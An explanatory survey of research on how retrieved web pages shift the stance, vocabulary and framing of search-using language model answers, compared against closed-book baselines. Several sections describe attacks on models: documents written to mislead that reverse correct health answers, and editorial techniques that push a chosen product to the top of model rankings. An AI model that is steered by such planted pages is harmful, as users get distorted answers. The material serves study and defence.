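# How search results shape a language model's framing of an answer, and how to tell that framing from what the model learned in training

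## What a search-using model reads and what it already knows

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts such text well. The weights contain no information about events after the training data ends, and their coverage of many subjects is patchy. Many chat assistants therefore search the web before they answer. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt before the model writes its answer.

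A search-using model draws on two kinds of material when it answers. One is the context, which is all the text it receives, including the question, any instructions and the retrieved documents. The other is learned knowledge, which is whatever the model can produce from its weights without retrieved documents. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge. Either can supply a fact or a way of putting it, such as a loaded word or a habit of mentioning the costs first. The answer combines both in a single text, and the reader may want to know which one a slant came from. In the published keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) concludes that researchers still poorly understand how and when models use or ignore the retrieved text.

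### One question on its way through the system

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Is congestion pricing good for cities?" Congestion pricing is a fee that drivers pay to enter a busy part of a city. This invented example, including its web pages and figures, recurs throughout.

The assistant may not search at all. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge. The congestion question may involve both, because the economic argument is old but results from particular cities may be recent. A developer can encourage or discourage searching in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question.

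If the model does search, it writes a query that may not repeat the user's words. In Anthropic's example, a request for the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth becomes "claude shannon birth date". That rewording is unlikely to cause problems, but for the congestion question the model might write "congestion pricing effects on cities" or "congestion pricing cost to drivers", and the two would bring up different pages.

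A retriever then ranks candidate documents and passes on pieces of them. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, built a typical pipeline for a test set. They split each document into 500-token passages, with neighbours overlapping by 50 tokens. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. For each question they fetched the ten closest passages from a collection, had another language model score them for relevance on a ten-point scale, and kept the best three. Splitting and each round of selection can affect framing. For example, a passage that calls the fee a "driver tax" may reach the model without the paragraph further down the same page that gives the other side.

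In the invented example, the search returns five pages, A to E. Pages A and B use the term "driver tax" for the fee, and the other three use different terms, such as "congestion charge".

The passages now enter the prompt, though how this happens varies between commercial systems. Anthropic's basic search tool loads every result into the context. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs code to filter the results, so some text is removed before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its model can run a search, open a page or look for something within a page, and a setting controls how much of the result text the model gets. A model can also search more than once. Anthropic estimates one to three searches for a query about a single fact and ten or more for comparative research, and OpenAI describes reasoning models that refine their searches as they read the results.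 A page from the first search can therefore affect the second query and all the pages the model finds later, even if nothing from that page appears in the answer. OpenAI also notes that models often consult more pages than they cite. Developers can request the full list of consulted pages, which is a better starting point than the citations for tracing a framing.

Last comes the writing. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. In the notation of Trinh and colleagues, slightly simplified, the probability of a whole answer Y is

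$$p_\theta(Y \mid C, X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid C, X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here X is the question and any instructions, C is the set of retrieved passages, θ is the weights, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. Each factor on the right is a single number that depends on the passages and the weights together, with no separate value for each. The phrase "driver tax" on pages A and B may make "tax" more probable after the words "congestion pricing is a", but the weights may already have made it fairly probable, and the output token is the same in both cases. Each factor is also conditioned on the answer so far, which appears to the right of the bar. If the first sentence calls the fee a tax, every later sentence depends on that choice as well as on the pages.

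No step in generating an answer marks a word as coming from a page or from the weights, and a citation may not show what caused the sentence it supports. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) could usually tell from a small model's internal activity whether a name it produced came from the prompt or from memory. That result covers only names, and the internal activity isn't visible in the text that a user reads.

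### What framing consists of

Framing is the choice of terms, emphasis, order, stance, confidence and omissions with which an answer presents its facts. Here is the answer that the assistant gives in the invented example:

> Congestion pricing is in effect a tax on drivers. Entering the city centre costs $10 a day, and commuters with no bus or train nearby have to pay it. Supporters point out that traffic in the centre fell by 12 per cent in the first year and that the money goes to buses.

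And here is another that it might have given:

> Congestion pricing reduces traffic. Traffic in the city centre fell by 12 per cent in the first year of a $10 daily charge. The money goes to buses. Commuters with no bus or train nearby have to pay the charge.

The two answers contain the same facts, but they use different terms ("tax" and "charge") and put the facts in a different order. The first opens with the cost and the second with the fall in traffic, and each gives the most weight to what it opens with. "Supporters point out" makes the traffic figure seem less certain by attributing it to one side of a dispute, whereas the second answer states it as fact. Neither answer says whether the policy is good for cities, yet most readers would take the first as leaning towards no and the second as leaning towards yes. Omission is harder to notice because readers can't see what was left out.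 If the assistant had dropped its last sentence, the rest would still have been true, but the policy would have seemed to have costs and no benefits.

To call a framing "learned", we need some idea of what the model would have written without search results. For simple facts, Brink and colleagues tested this by withholding a Wikipedia passage and prompting the model for a name with three kinds of prompt. They counted the name as known if any of the prompts produced it. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) produced roughly half of the names. The equivalent for framing is a closed-book answer, given with search switched off and no documents supplied. The framing of that answer is the learned framing for that question.

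A frame can't be checked against a single correct string, however, and a model may have learned more than one frame for the same subject. Augenstein describes conflicts within a model's weights that arise when the training text contradicts itself, and her group's test data include disputable facts that vary with the viewpoint. Congestion pricing is surely that kind of subject. A model trained on much of the public argument about it has learned from many uses of both "driver tax" and "congestion charge", and its closed-book answers may favor one term in one run and the other in the next.

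### Where a frame can come from

The retrieved pages are the obvious explanation for the framing in the example, and search results do measurably shift the stance of answers. But the wording and assumptions of the question can shift it too. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models and three closed commercial ones on pairs of political questions. Each pair asked about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposite camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones. In the open models, assumptions built into the question had a larger average effect than vocabulary, 1.22 points against 0.88 on a five-point scale. This comparison is a little rough, because the questions with opposed assumptions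 were separate formulations and part of the effect may be the model engaging with the assumption. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. Good accuracy on each phrasing of a question did not guarantee consistent answers between phrasings, although the facts stayed fixed.

The user in the example asked a fairly plain question with no loaded terms. If anything, "good for cities" directs attention to the city and away from the individual driver. If the user had asked "Is the driver tax good for cities?", that wording would be enough to explain the answer without pages A and B.

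Instructions may also shape the framing, and users often cannot see them. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared prompts that told a model to support or challenge a view with prompts that did neither. The instructions steered the answers. Without them, the differences were generally smaller and were not statistically significant on six of the ten topics, although two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, still showed significant effects. A company that runs an assistant could put such an instruction in its system prompt. The context may also include information about the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that answers to a user described as liberal and to one described as conservative differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model.

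The remaining cause is training, which is the hardest to isolate because it is present in every run. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that models may respond to political vocabulary because the training data link certain words to certain camps, and that the later training stage, in which developers reward answers that people prefer, may teach models to agree with the user. Their experiment tests neither idea, but its results hint that causes combine. Relative to neutral survey questions, wording from the side that the researchers labelled "pro" moved answers by 0.74 points on average, while wording from the "anti" side moved them by only 0.23 in the opposite direction. One possible reading is that wording has more effect when it matches the model's existing leaning. If so, pages A and B might strongly affect one model and barely affect another, and a finding about one assistant would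 be weak evidence about others.

### Supporting a statement and causing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of attributing a model's statement to a source. Corroborative attribution identifies a document that supports the statement, whether or not the document caused it. The test might be whether the document contains the same words, or whether the statement paraphrases it or follows from it. None of these tests involves the model, so the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to produce the statement.

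Corroborative and contributive methods can give different results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A corroborative method may find nothing, because no document supports the false statement, while a contributive method would find the passage that the model misread. In the congestion example, page A supports the phrase "a tax on drivers", since "driver tax" is almost the same wording. But the model might have written the phrase whatever pages it had been given, so page A isn't necessarily the reason it appears in the answer.

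The text of an answer doesn't show where its framing came from, so a claim about what caused the framing has to be a claim about what the model would have written without that cause. Worledge and colleagues define contribution first for training documents, by comparison with a model trained without the document. In an appendix, they extend the idea to documents in the prompt by asking what the output would have been without the source. Source-induced framing is therefore framing that would not have appeared, or would have appeared less often, if the retrieved documents had been different or absent. The definition includes "less often" because the software normally picks tokens partly at random, so one answer written with the pages and one written without them may differ by chance.

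The comparison also needs a rule for what counts as a difference. Worledge and colleagues use the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changed this to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, but if it changed only to "3,475,000 meters", the source did not, because the claim is the same. This rule works for facts, but under it the two congestion answers above would count as almost the same, because they differ in framing and barely in their claims. A test for framing has to compare the terms, the order and the other parts of the frame, even when the facts stay the same.

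"Otherwise" can mean several things. The assistant might have answered with no search, with only pages C, D and E, or with five different pages, and each alternative could give a different verdict on the same sentence. Removing only page A could be misleading, because page B contains the same phrase and may be enough to keep it in the answer. This is overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough. The two causes can also be a page and what the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues describe a passage of software documentation that correctly says a certain command works in an older version of a program. The model may have learned the same fact in training, so removing the passage changes little, and the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. An irrelevant passage would score just as low. If the assistant still writes "a tax on drivers" without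 pages A and B, those pages weren't necessary for the phrase, but they might have been enough to produce it in a model that didn't already tend to use it.

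## How far search results move the stance of an answer

Stance is the easiest part of framing to measure, because a person or another model can read an answer and decide which side it takes. Researchers can keep the question the same, change the documents and count how many answers change sides.

### True documents that argue for one side

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, did this with documents that were accurate but one-sided. Their 210 questions covered 42 contested topics, such as selling birth control over the counter and using electronic voting machines. For each topic, a language model wrote seven short documents in favor and seven against, based on passages from real arguments. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents. After settling their disagreements, they judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim in those documents and that each document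 took the intended side.

The supporting documents went into one copy of a large collection and the opposing documents into another. For each question, a retriever picked the five best matches from one copy, and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, answered from them in three to five sentences. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, then labelled the answer as pro, neutral or con. These labels count as +1, 0 and −1, and the stance score is their average:

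$$s = \frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q \in Q'} v(a_q), \qquad v(a_q) \in \{+1, 0, -1\}$$

Here a_q is the answer to question q, v is the value of its label, and Q′ is the set of questions with a usable answer. The score is the share of pro answers minus the share of con answers. Refusals and blocked answers don't count, because they express no stance and scoring them as 0 would make the model look more neutral than it was.

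Yang and colleagues ran the test with two, four, five and seven added documents per topic:

| Average share of added documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The scores always fell on the side of the added documents and moved further at every step. None of the eight 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

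The percentages in the first column give the added documents as a share of the debate documents on a topic, averaged over the topics, not as a share of what the model read. At the 18.9% level, the five documents in the prompt included an average of 1.74 added ones (35%) in the supporting run and 1.42 (28%) in the opposing run, so "less than a fifth" considerably understates the share the model read. That share was close to the one in the congestion example, where two of the five pages call the fee a "driver tax".

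The score is also an average over many questions, so you can infer little from it about any one answer. A score of +0.37 could mean that 37% of the answers were pro and the rest neutral, or that 65% were pro and 28% con. With no one-sided documents added, Claude scored +0.043, so seven supporting documents per topic raised the score by about 0.33. An answer can move by at most two points, from con to pro, so at least one answer in six must have changed its label, and at least one in three if none moved by more than one point. The score doesn't measure changes of wording or emphasis that didn't change the label.

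The +0.043 also matters at the lowest dose, 6.4%. Yang and colleagues compare their scores with zero, but the interval for the supporting documents at that dose runs from +0.014 to +0.215. It excludes zero but includes +0.043, so those documents may have made no difference. The evidence is stronger for supporting documents from 11.9% upwards, and for opposing documents at every level. The comparison with +0.043 is a little loose, because that figure is an estimate from an earlier run with no record of the exact model version.

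### Documents, prompt and judge

Only the documents changed between the supporting and opposing runs, so they are by far the best explanation for the difference in stance. This effect is the source-induced framing defined earlier.

It is harder to tell how far the documents pulled Claude from its learned stance, because Yang and colleagues collected no closed-book answers. Claude had documents available when it wrote the answers used for their clean score, so the score reflects both the balance of those documents and what Claude had learned. They acknowledge that when a model already leans the same way as the retrieved material, the answer may reflect both.

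The prompt also gave the documents unusual influence over the answer. It instructed the model to use only the retrieved documents, to ground every claim in them, and not to refuse, ask for more information or say that the documents were insufficient. An ordinary assistant could add an argument learned in training, search again or warn the user when the pages all favor one side. The same five passages would probably shift its stance less, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. However, a real search can return more one-sided results than the study used, with all five pages favoring the same position.

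The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-5 mini. It agreed with reference labels on 45 of 50 answers, but that check is limited because another model suggested the labels before one of the researchers reviewed them, and all 50 answers came from clean runs. Still, a judge that simply favored "pro" would raise the scores in both runs, not raise them in one and lower them in the other. Stock phrases from the one-sided documents might also affect the judge's scores when an answer repeats them, though they might well affect a human reader in the same way.

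### Four other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9% level with four more models, using the same questions, retrieved documents and judge. The last column below is the distance between the two runs.

| Model | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
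| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

Supporting documents shifted the stance of Gemma, a Google model, about as much as they shifted the other models, but opposing documents barely moved it, and its interval for the opposing run reaches zero. Gemma may be less responsive to opposing arguments, or it may have leaned towards "pro" to begin with, so that its stance had further to move. The table has no clean score for Gemma, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

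The distance between the supporting and opposing runs avoids this problem because the starting point cancels out. By this measure, all five models moved, but Gemma moved a little over half as far as the other four. Refusals and blocked answers don't explain the difference. They removed 18 of Gemma's 210 answers in the supporting run and 9 in the opposing run, but even if all of these had sided with the added documents, the distance would have been only about 0.51.

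### Changing the documents or instructing the model

Yang and colleagues also tried to undo the shift in two ways. First, they warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and instructed it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side rather than adopt one side's framing. Second, they changed the mix of documents. A small classifier labelled the top 20 search results by stance, and software then chose two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, looking further down the ranking if a category ran short.

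Rebalancing the documents worked much better than the instruction. At the 18.9% level, the instruction alone moved the supporting-run score from +0.373 to +0.256 and the opposing-run score from −0.325 to −0.291. Rebalancing alone brought them to +0.153 and +0.038, and using both brought them to +0.024 and +0.019. The combination also brought the other four models' scores close to zero, although they stayed slightly positive after supporting documents, at +0.045 to +0.063.

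The instruction to be even-handed probably had so little effect because the prompt restricted the model to the documents. If the documents leave out the opposing case, the model can't present it without breaking that restriction. The same instruction might do more in an assistant that is free to use what it learned in training.

In the opposing run, rebalancing still left about one of the added documents among the five, so it did not work by removing them. Another selection method, which favors documents that differ in content, left slightly fewer (0.90 against 0.99), but its score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for rebalancing. Documents can use different arguments and still all argue for the same side. A one-sided page seems to matter less when the pages around it supply the other side.

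Rebalancing depends on correct labels, however. On one question about electronic voting, two documents defended voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mislabelled the attacks as opposition to the machines. The supposedly balanced set therefore contained four supporting documents, one neutral document and no opposing ones. On another question, about over-the-counter birth control, the classifier labelled all five documents correctly and none had been added, but there was no neutral document. The model read three supporting documents and two opposing ones, and its answer was still in favour. Either the extra supporting document or the model's learned stance might explain that. A closed-book answer would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

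### Health questions with a closed-book baseline

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) included closed-book answers, which models give without search results. The researchers measured how often the stance of an answer matched the medical evidence on 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. Each question came with real web documents that expert assessors had labelled helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (wrong or misleading). The researchers also used documents that a language model had written to mislead. The most effective of these were the ones it wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

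Here are the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, when the user asked a plain question:

| What the model read | Correct stance, general health | Correct stance, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| One helpful document | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| One harmful document | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| One document written from scratch to mislead | 4.4% | 19.2% |

A single document reversed many answers that the model would have got right without it. The baselines are rough because they come from 27 and 22 questions, and the interval for general health runs from 74.1% to 100%, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the fall to 37.7%. Five other models showed the same broad pattern. GPT-5, for example, fell from 81.6% to 43.4% on general health after one harmful document.

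The pages moved the models' answers less on COVID-19 than on the other questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models more heavily to resist misinformation on that subject. If so, what a model learned in training limits how far a page can move its answer. But the COVID-19 pages were news articles, while the pages for the other questions came from a general web crawl, so the COVID-19 pages may have been less persuasive.

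Adding a helpful document to a misleading one only partly restored correct answers. On general health questions whose wording assumed the correct answer, GPT-4.1 took the correct stance 1.7% of the time after reading only a document written from scratch to mislead. When it also read a helpful document, that rose to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on which document came first. With no documents, the rate for questions with that wording was much higher, at 92.5%.

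The balance of helpful and misleading passages in a larger set mattered even more. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten passages, with eight of one kind and two of the other. When eight were helpful, it took the correct stance on almost every question. When eight were misleading passages written from scratch, it took the correct stance on only 4.35% of general health questions, even though the other two passages were helpful. The majority always came first in the prompt, so this test can't separate the effect of number from that of position. Number is the more likely cause, because order made little difference in the tests with two documents.

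These experiments supply the baseline that Yang and colleagues lack, but they use questions that have correct answers and documents, many of which contain false claims. In the stance experiment, the questions had no agreed answer and the added documents were accurate. The health results therefore show that a page can override an answer the model learned in training, but not how easily an accurate, selective page would do so.

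### When the model already leans

A closed-book baseline can also reveal a lean the model learned in training. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, using multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to choose which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't include this, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is zero if the model has no lean, positive if it leans towards historically advantaged groups, and negative if it leans the other way.

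Zhang and colleagues collected 66,695 sentences, some expressing a stereotype and others reversing it, and used each as a document. The model read the ten best matches for each question. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the gender score on questions like the one above was 5.16 without documents, 14.53 with stereotypes and 4.51 with reversed stereotypes. The corresponding race scores were 10.00, 24.95 and 6.49.

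The main English comparison covers five models and four kinds of bias. When the text left the answer open, documents with stereotypes produced a higher score than documents with reversed stereotypes in all 20 combinations of model and bias. Compared with closed-book answers, documents with stereotypes raised the score in 17 combinations and lowered it in three. For example, GPT-3.5 already had a strong age bias, with a closed-book score of 41.79. Documents that stereotyped people by age lowered the score to 32.61, and documents that reversed those stereotypes lowered it to 17.83.

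Retrieved documents can move an answer towards the side they take, and their mere presence may also change how strongly the model expresses a lean it already had. Someone who only compared GPT-3.5's answers with and without the stereotypes would conclude that the stereotypes made the model fairer. Comparing its answers given the stereotypes with its answers given the reversed stereotypes shows which way the content moved them.

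An even mix of documents did not guarantee neutrality either. When Zhang and colleagues searched the whole collection, about half of the retrieved sentences on gender were stereotypes. GPT-3.5's gender score still rose from 5.16 to 11.31, while that of Alibaba's Qwen-14B fell from 3.77 to 0.55. The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current assistants, because the models are old and blunt one-sentence stereotypes are very different from ordinary web pages.

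### What commercial chatbots cite

Commercial assistants choose their own search terms and pages, so outsiders can rarely control what the model reads. People who audit these products therefore tend to count citations or wrong answers instead of measuring how far the search results shift an answer's stance.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited seven chatbots for their use of "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local newspapers but don't disclose their political backers. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* in September. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. The citation rate was highest for ChatGPT, at 70.8%, and lowest for Grok, at 29.2%. These rates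 represent 17 and 7 of the 24 answers from each chatbot, so the ranking of the chatbots in between is shaky.

NewsGuard's 48.2% comes from a test based on recent coverage by six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a Taiwanese news report. The questions were therefore about topics that a partisan page already covered, so the figure is not the rate for election questions in general. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may reflect how much each side published more than any political preference in the chatbots, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often, as Novaknown reports.

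NewsGuard's analysts drew a stronger conclusion from this, writing that voters were being served "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). That may be true of some answers, but the published figures count citations. They don't show how many answers adopted the stance of the site they cited, or what the chatbots would have written without it.

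NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), published shortly before the election, comes closer to showing an effect on framing. NPR's journalists asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The top of the answer said that the Democrat Sean McCann had the "Most detailed published affordability plan". ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. According to Huo, who reported the story, Google's products avoided promoting such sites.

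ChatGPT's statement about McCann might be accurate. If someone publishes 16 stories about one candidate and none about his opponents, his plan may well be the most detailed one a search can find. "Most detailed published plan" then depends partly on how much his supporters have published, although a voter could easily read it as a judgement of the candidates. NPR did not report an answer to the same question with the Beacon left out, so the case illustrates how a site could shape an answer but does not prove that the Beacon did.

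### False claims and lopsided selections

In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported a more encouraging result. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than an ordinary page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse, and those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of the stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

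The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. A chatbot can evidently cite a propaganda site and still reject its story, which is another reason not to treat NewsGuard's election figures as a measure of stance.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the stance experiment, because the two tests measure different things. A false claim usually contradicts something, such as a fact-check, a news report or what the model learned in training. The stories in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for many of the chatbots to have learned about them in training, so search results must often have supplied the correction. In the health experiment, GPT-4.1 did very badly when it had only a misleading document to read and much better when it also had a helpful one. A good part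 of a model's resistance to falsehood may therefore come from reading contrary evidence.

A true but one-sided selection of pages contains no such contradiction. Suppose all five pages about congestion pricing report real drawbacks, such as the $10 charge, the commuters with no bus and the shops that lost customers. A model could check every claim and find no errors. To notice the problem, it would have to look for what the pages leave out, either by searching for the fall in traffic or by remembering that such charges often reduce it. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used ruled out both further searching and the use of remembered facts.

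No experiment here gave the same model both false and one-sided documents on the same topics, so this explanation is an inference from separate tests. But it fits the finding that supplying the missing side worked far better than telling the model to be fair. It also implies that common quality checks can miss the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that RAGAS, a widely used set of measures, scores an answer on whether it is consistent with the retrieved text and relevant to the question. An answer that faithfully repeats five one-sided pages can do well on both.

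## Which features of a page carry its framing into the answer

The experiments in the last section swapped whole documents, so they don't show which features of a page carry its framing into the answer. Page A in the congestion example calls the fee a "driver tax", but it may also match the user's question closely, open with a complaint, have a recent date or repeat points from page B. To find out which of these matters, a researcher has to change one of them and keep the rest of the page the same.

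### Relevance to the question

An influential early experiment found that style hardly matters. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and used Google to find real web pages on each side. From each page they took the 512-token passage closest to the question. A model then read one passage for Yes and one for No and gave a one-word answer, with an instruction to use only the text provided. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it:

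$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\big]$$

Here p_yes is the passage for Yes, q is the question, P_q,no is the set of passages for No, and f is the model's answer. The inner bracket is 1 when the model answers Yes and 0 when it doesn't, and 𝔼 is the average over the opposing passages. Wan and colleagues tested every pair of passages in both orders so that position would not affect the result.

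They then had another model edit the Yes passages, and compared each edit with a harmless one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Edits of style, such as adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective, mostly had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Edits that made the passage more relevant raised it, even when they changed very little. One of these only added "The following text is about the question" and the question itself at the top. Among the unedited passages, those more similar to the question also had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4.

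This gives the user's wording a second way to affect the answer. If someone asks about a "driver tax", pages A and B match the question better than the other three, so they may rank higher in the search results and influence the model's answer more.

### Persuasive presentation

More recent work has found that presentation has large effects. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) introduces FramingBench, which concerns the comparison articles that assistants read when asked, for example, for the best magnesium supplement. These articles often use editorial techniques to influence buyers. FramingBench applies 19 of these techniques, taken from research on communication and advertising, to documents about ten kinds of product. It keeps the product specifications the same, so a model that ranked products by their specifications would give the same ranking each time.

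None of the seven models, which included Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, did so. One of the 19 techniques put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. That result doesn't show the typical effect, and how much the technique helped depends on how often the product would have come first anyway. Still, it is strong evidence that a page can change a recommendation without changing any facts about the products.

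Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Framing Matters*, that different framings of the same facts could significantly destabilize models' decisions in settings such as legal reasoning. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four Chinese models on news headlines. A headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe the models judged it to be, but adding the article reduced the bias in their severity judgments by 54 to 80%. An assistant that sees only titles and short extracts is therefore probably more susceptible to a page's framing than one that opens the page.

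These findings conflict with those of Wan and colleagues less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues' model had to choose between two passages that contradicted each other. When a model ranks several similar products, the options are much closer, and a small edit may be enough to change which one comes first. The edits also differed. References and an objective tone are signs of credibility, while advertising techniques are meant to make one option look attractive, and a model could easily ignore the first and respond to the second.

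The disagreement is also partly about what counts as style. Wan and colleagues raised a passage's win rate by adding a sentence that made its stance obvious. They classed this edit as relevance, but someone else could reasonably call it a change of framing. Some of the difference may also come from the models, since Wan and colleagues used Llama 2, GPT-4 and others of that generation. But neither team ran the other's test on its own models, so the size of that effect is unknown.

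For anyone tracing a slant, the most important difference is that the experiment used Yes or No answers. A one-word answer can't show whether a page affects word choice, emphasis or order. A page could supply every loaded term in a longer answer without changing the verdict, and the experiment could not detect this.

### Vocabulary and discourse

Two papers from 2026 looked at longer answers: *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues) and *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues). Both used a collection of 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 treatments, according to their abstracts, although a table in the second paper adds up to 1,107. About a tenth of the articles promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine.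 The rest followed international scientific standards.

A discourse, in this sense, is a habitual way of talking about a subject, and it shows up in the words that writers use together. Lexical Multidimensional Analysis looks for such habits in four steps:

1. Software compares the two groups of articles and lists the words that are unusually common in one of them. This gave 553 keywords for the controversial articles and 1,345 for the others.
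2. It finds the words that regularly occur within four words of a keyword, and keeps the 500 strongest pairs from each group. Near "patients", for example, the controversial articles favored "hospitalized", "early" and "mortality", and the others favored "efficacy", "safety" and "antibodies".
3. It records which pairs each article contains. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups variables that tend to occur together, then sorts the pairs into "dimensions", and every article gets a score on each dimension.
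4. A linguist reads the articles with the most extreme scores and describes what those at each end have in common.

Salari and colleagues found five dimensions and used three, taking five articles from each end. Articles at one end of the first dimension endorse hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs. Articles at the other end discuss the pandemic's effect on mental health, which is a different subject rather than an opposing view. "Ideology" in these papers therefore covers topic and genre as well as stance.

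To measure transfer, Salari and colleagues gave four models passages from one end of a dimension and asked questions on the matching topics. They joined all the answers for that end into one text and compared it with the original articles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For similarity of meaning, the numbers came from an embedding model. For similarity of wording, they came from word counts that give extra weight to distinctive words. Here are the averages for the four models, with and without the passages:

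| End of the dimension | Meaning, without | Meaning, with | Wording, without | Wording, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Mental health and other broad topics | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Comparison of treatments | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Statistical rigor | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Sharing of scientific results | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

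The answers moved towards the passages at four of the six ends and barely moved at the other two. The wording was already most similar at those two, perhaps because statements about ethics and data sharing use standard phrases that the models had learned in training, so the passages could add little new vocabulary. The researchers report four p-values for the effect of the passages, all below 0.05, but they describe one of them as not significant in their text and a different one as not significant in their table.

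However, the rise in similarity doesn't measure framing alone, because an answer that took only facts from the passages would also share words with them. The instructions also differed, since the model had to use only the passages when it had them and its own knowledge when it didn't. A better test would give the model two versions of each article that report the same findings in different vocabulary.

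### What prompting and temperature changed

Salari and colleagues also tried an "enhanced" prompt that named the discourse, described it, listed its typical vocabulary and told the model to reflect it. They conclude that this prompt strengthened the transfer. The gap in meaning scores between answers with and without passages did roughly double, from about 0.05 to 0.10, but mostly because the average for answers without passages fell from 0.77 to 0.73. For answers with passages, the average meaning score rose only from 0.827 to 0.835 and the average wording score from 0.80 to 0.82, so the passages had nearly all of their effect on these scores without the enhanced prompt.

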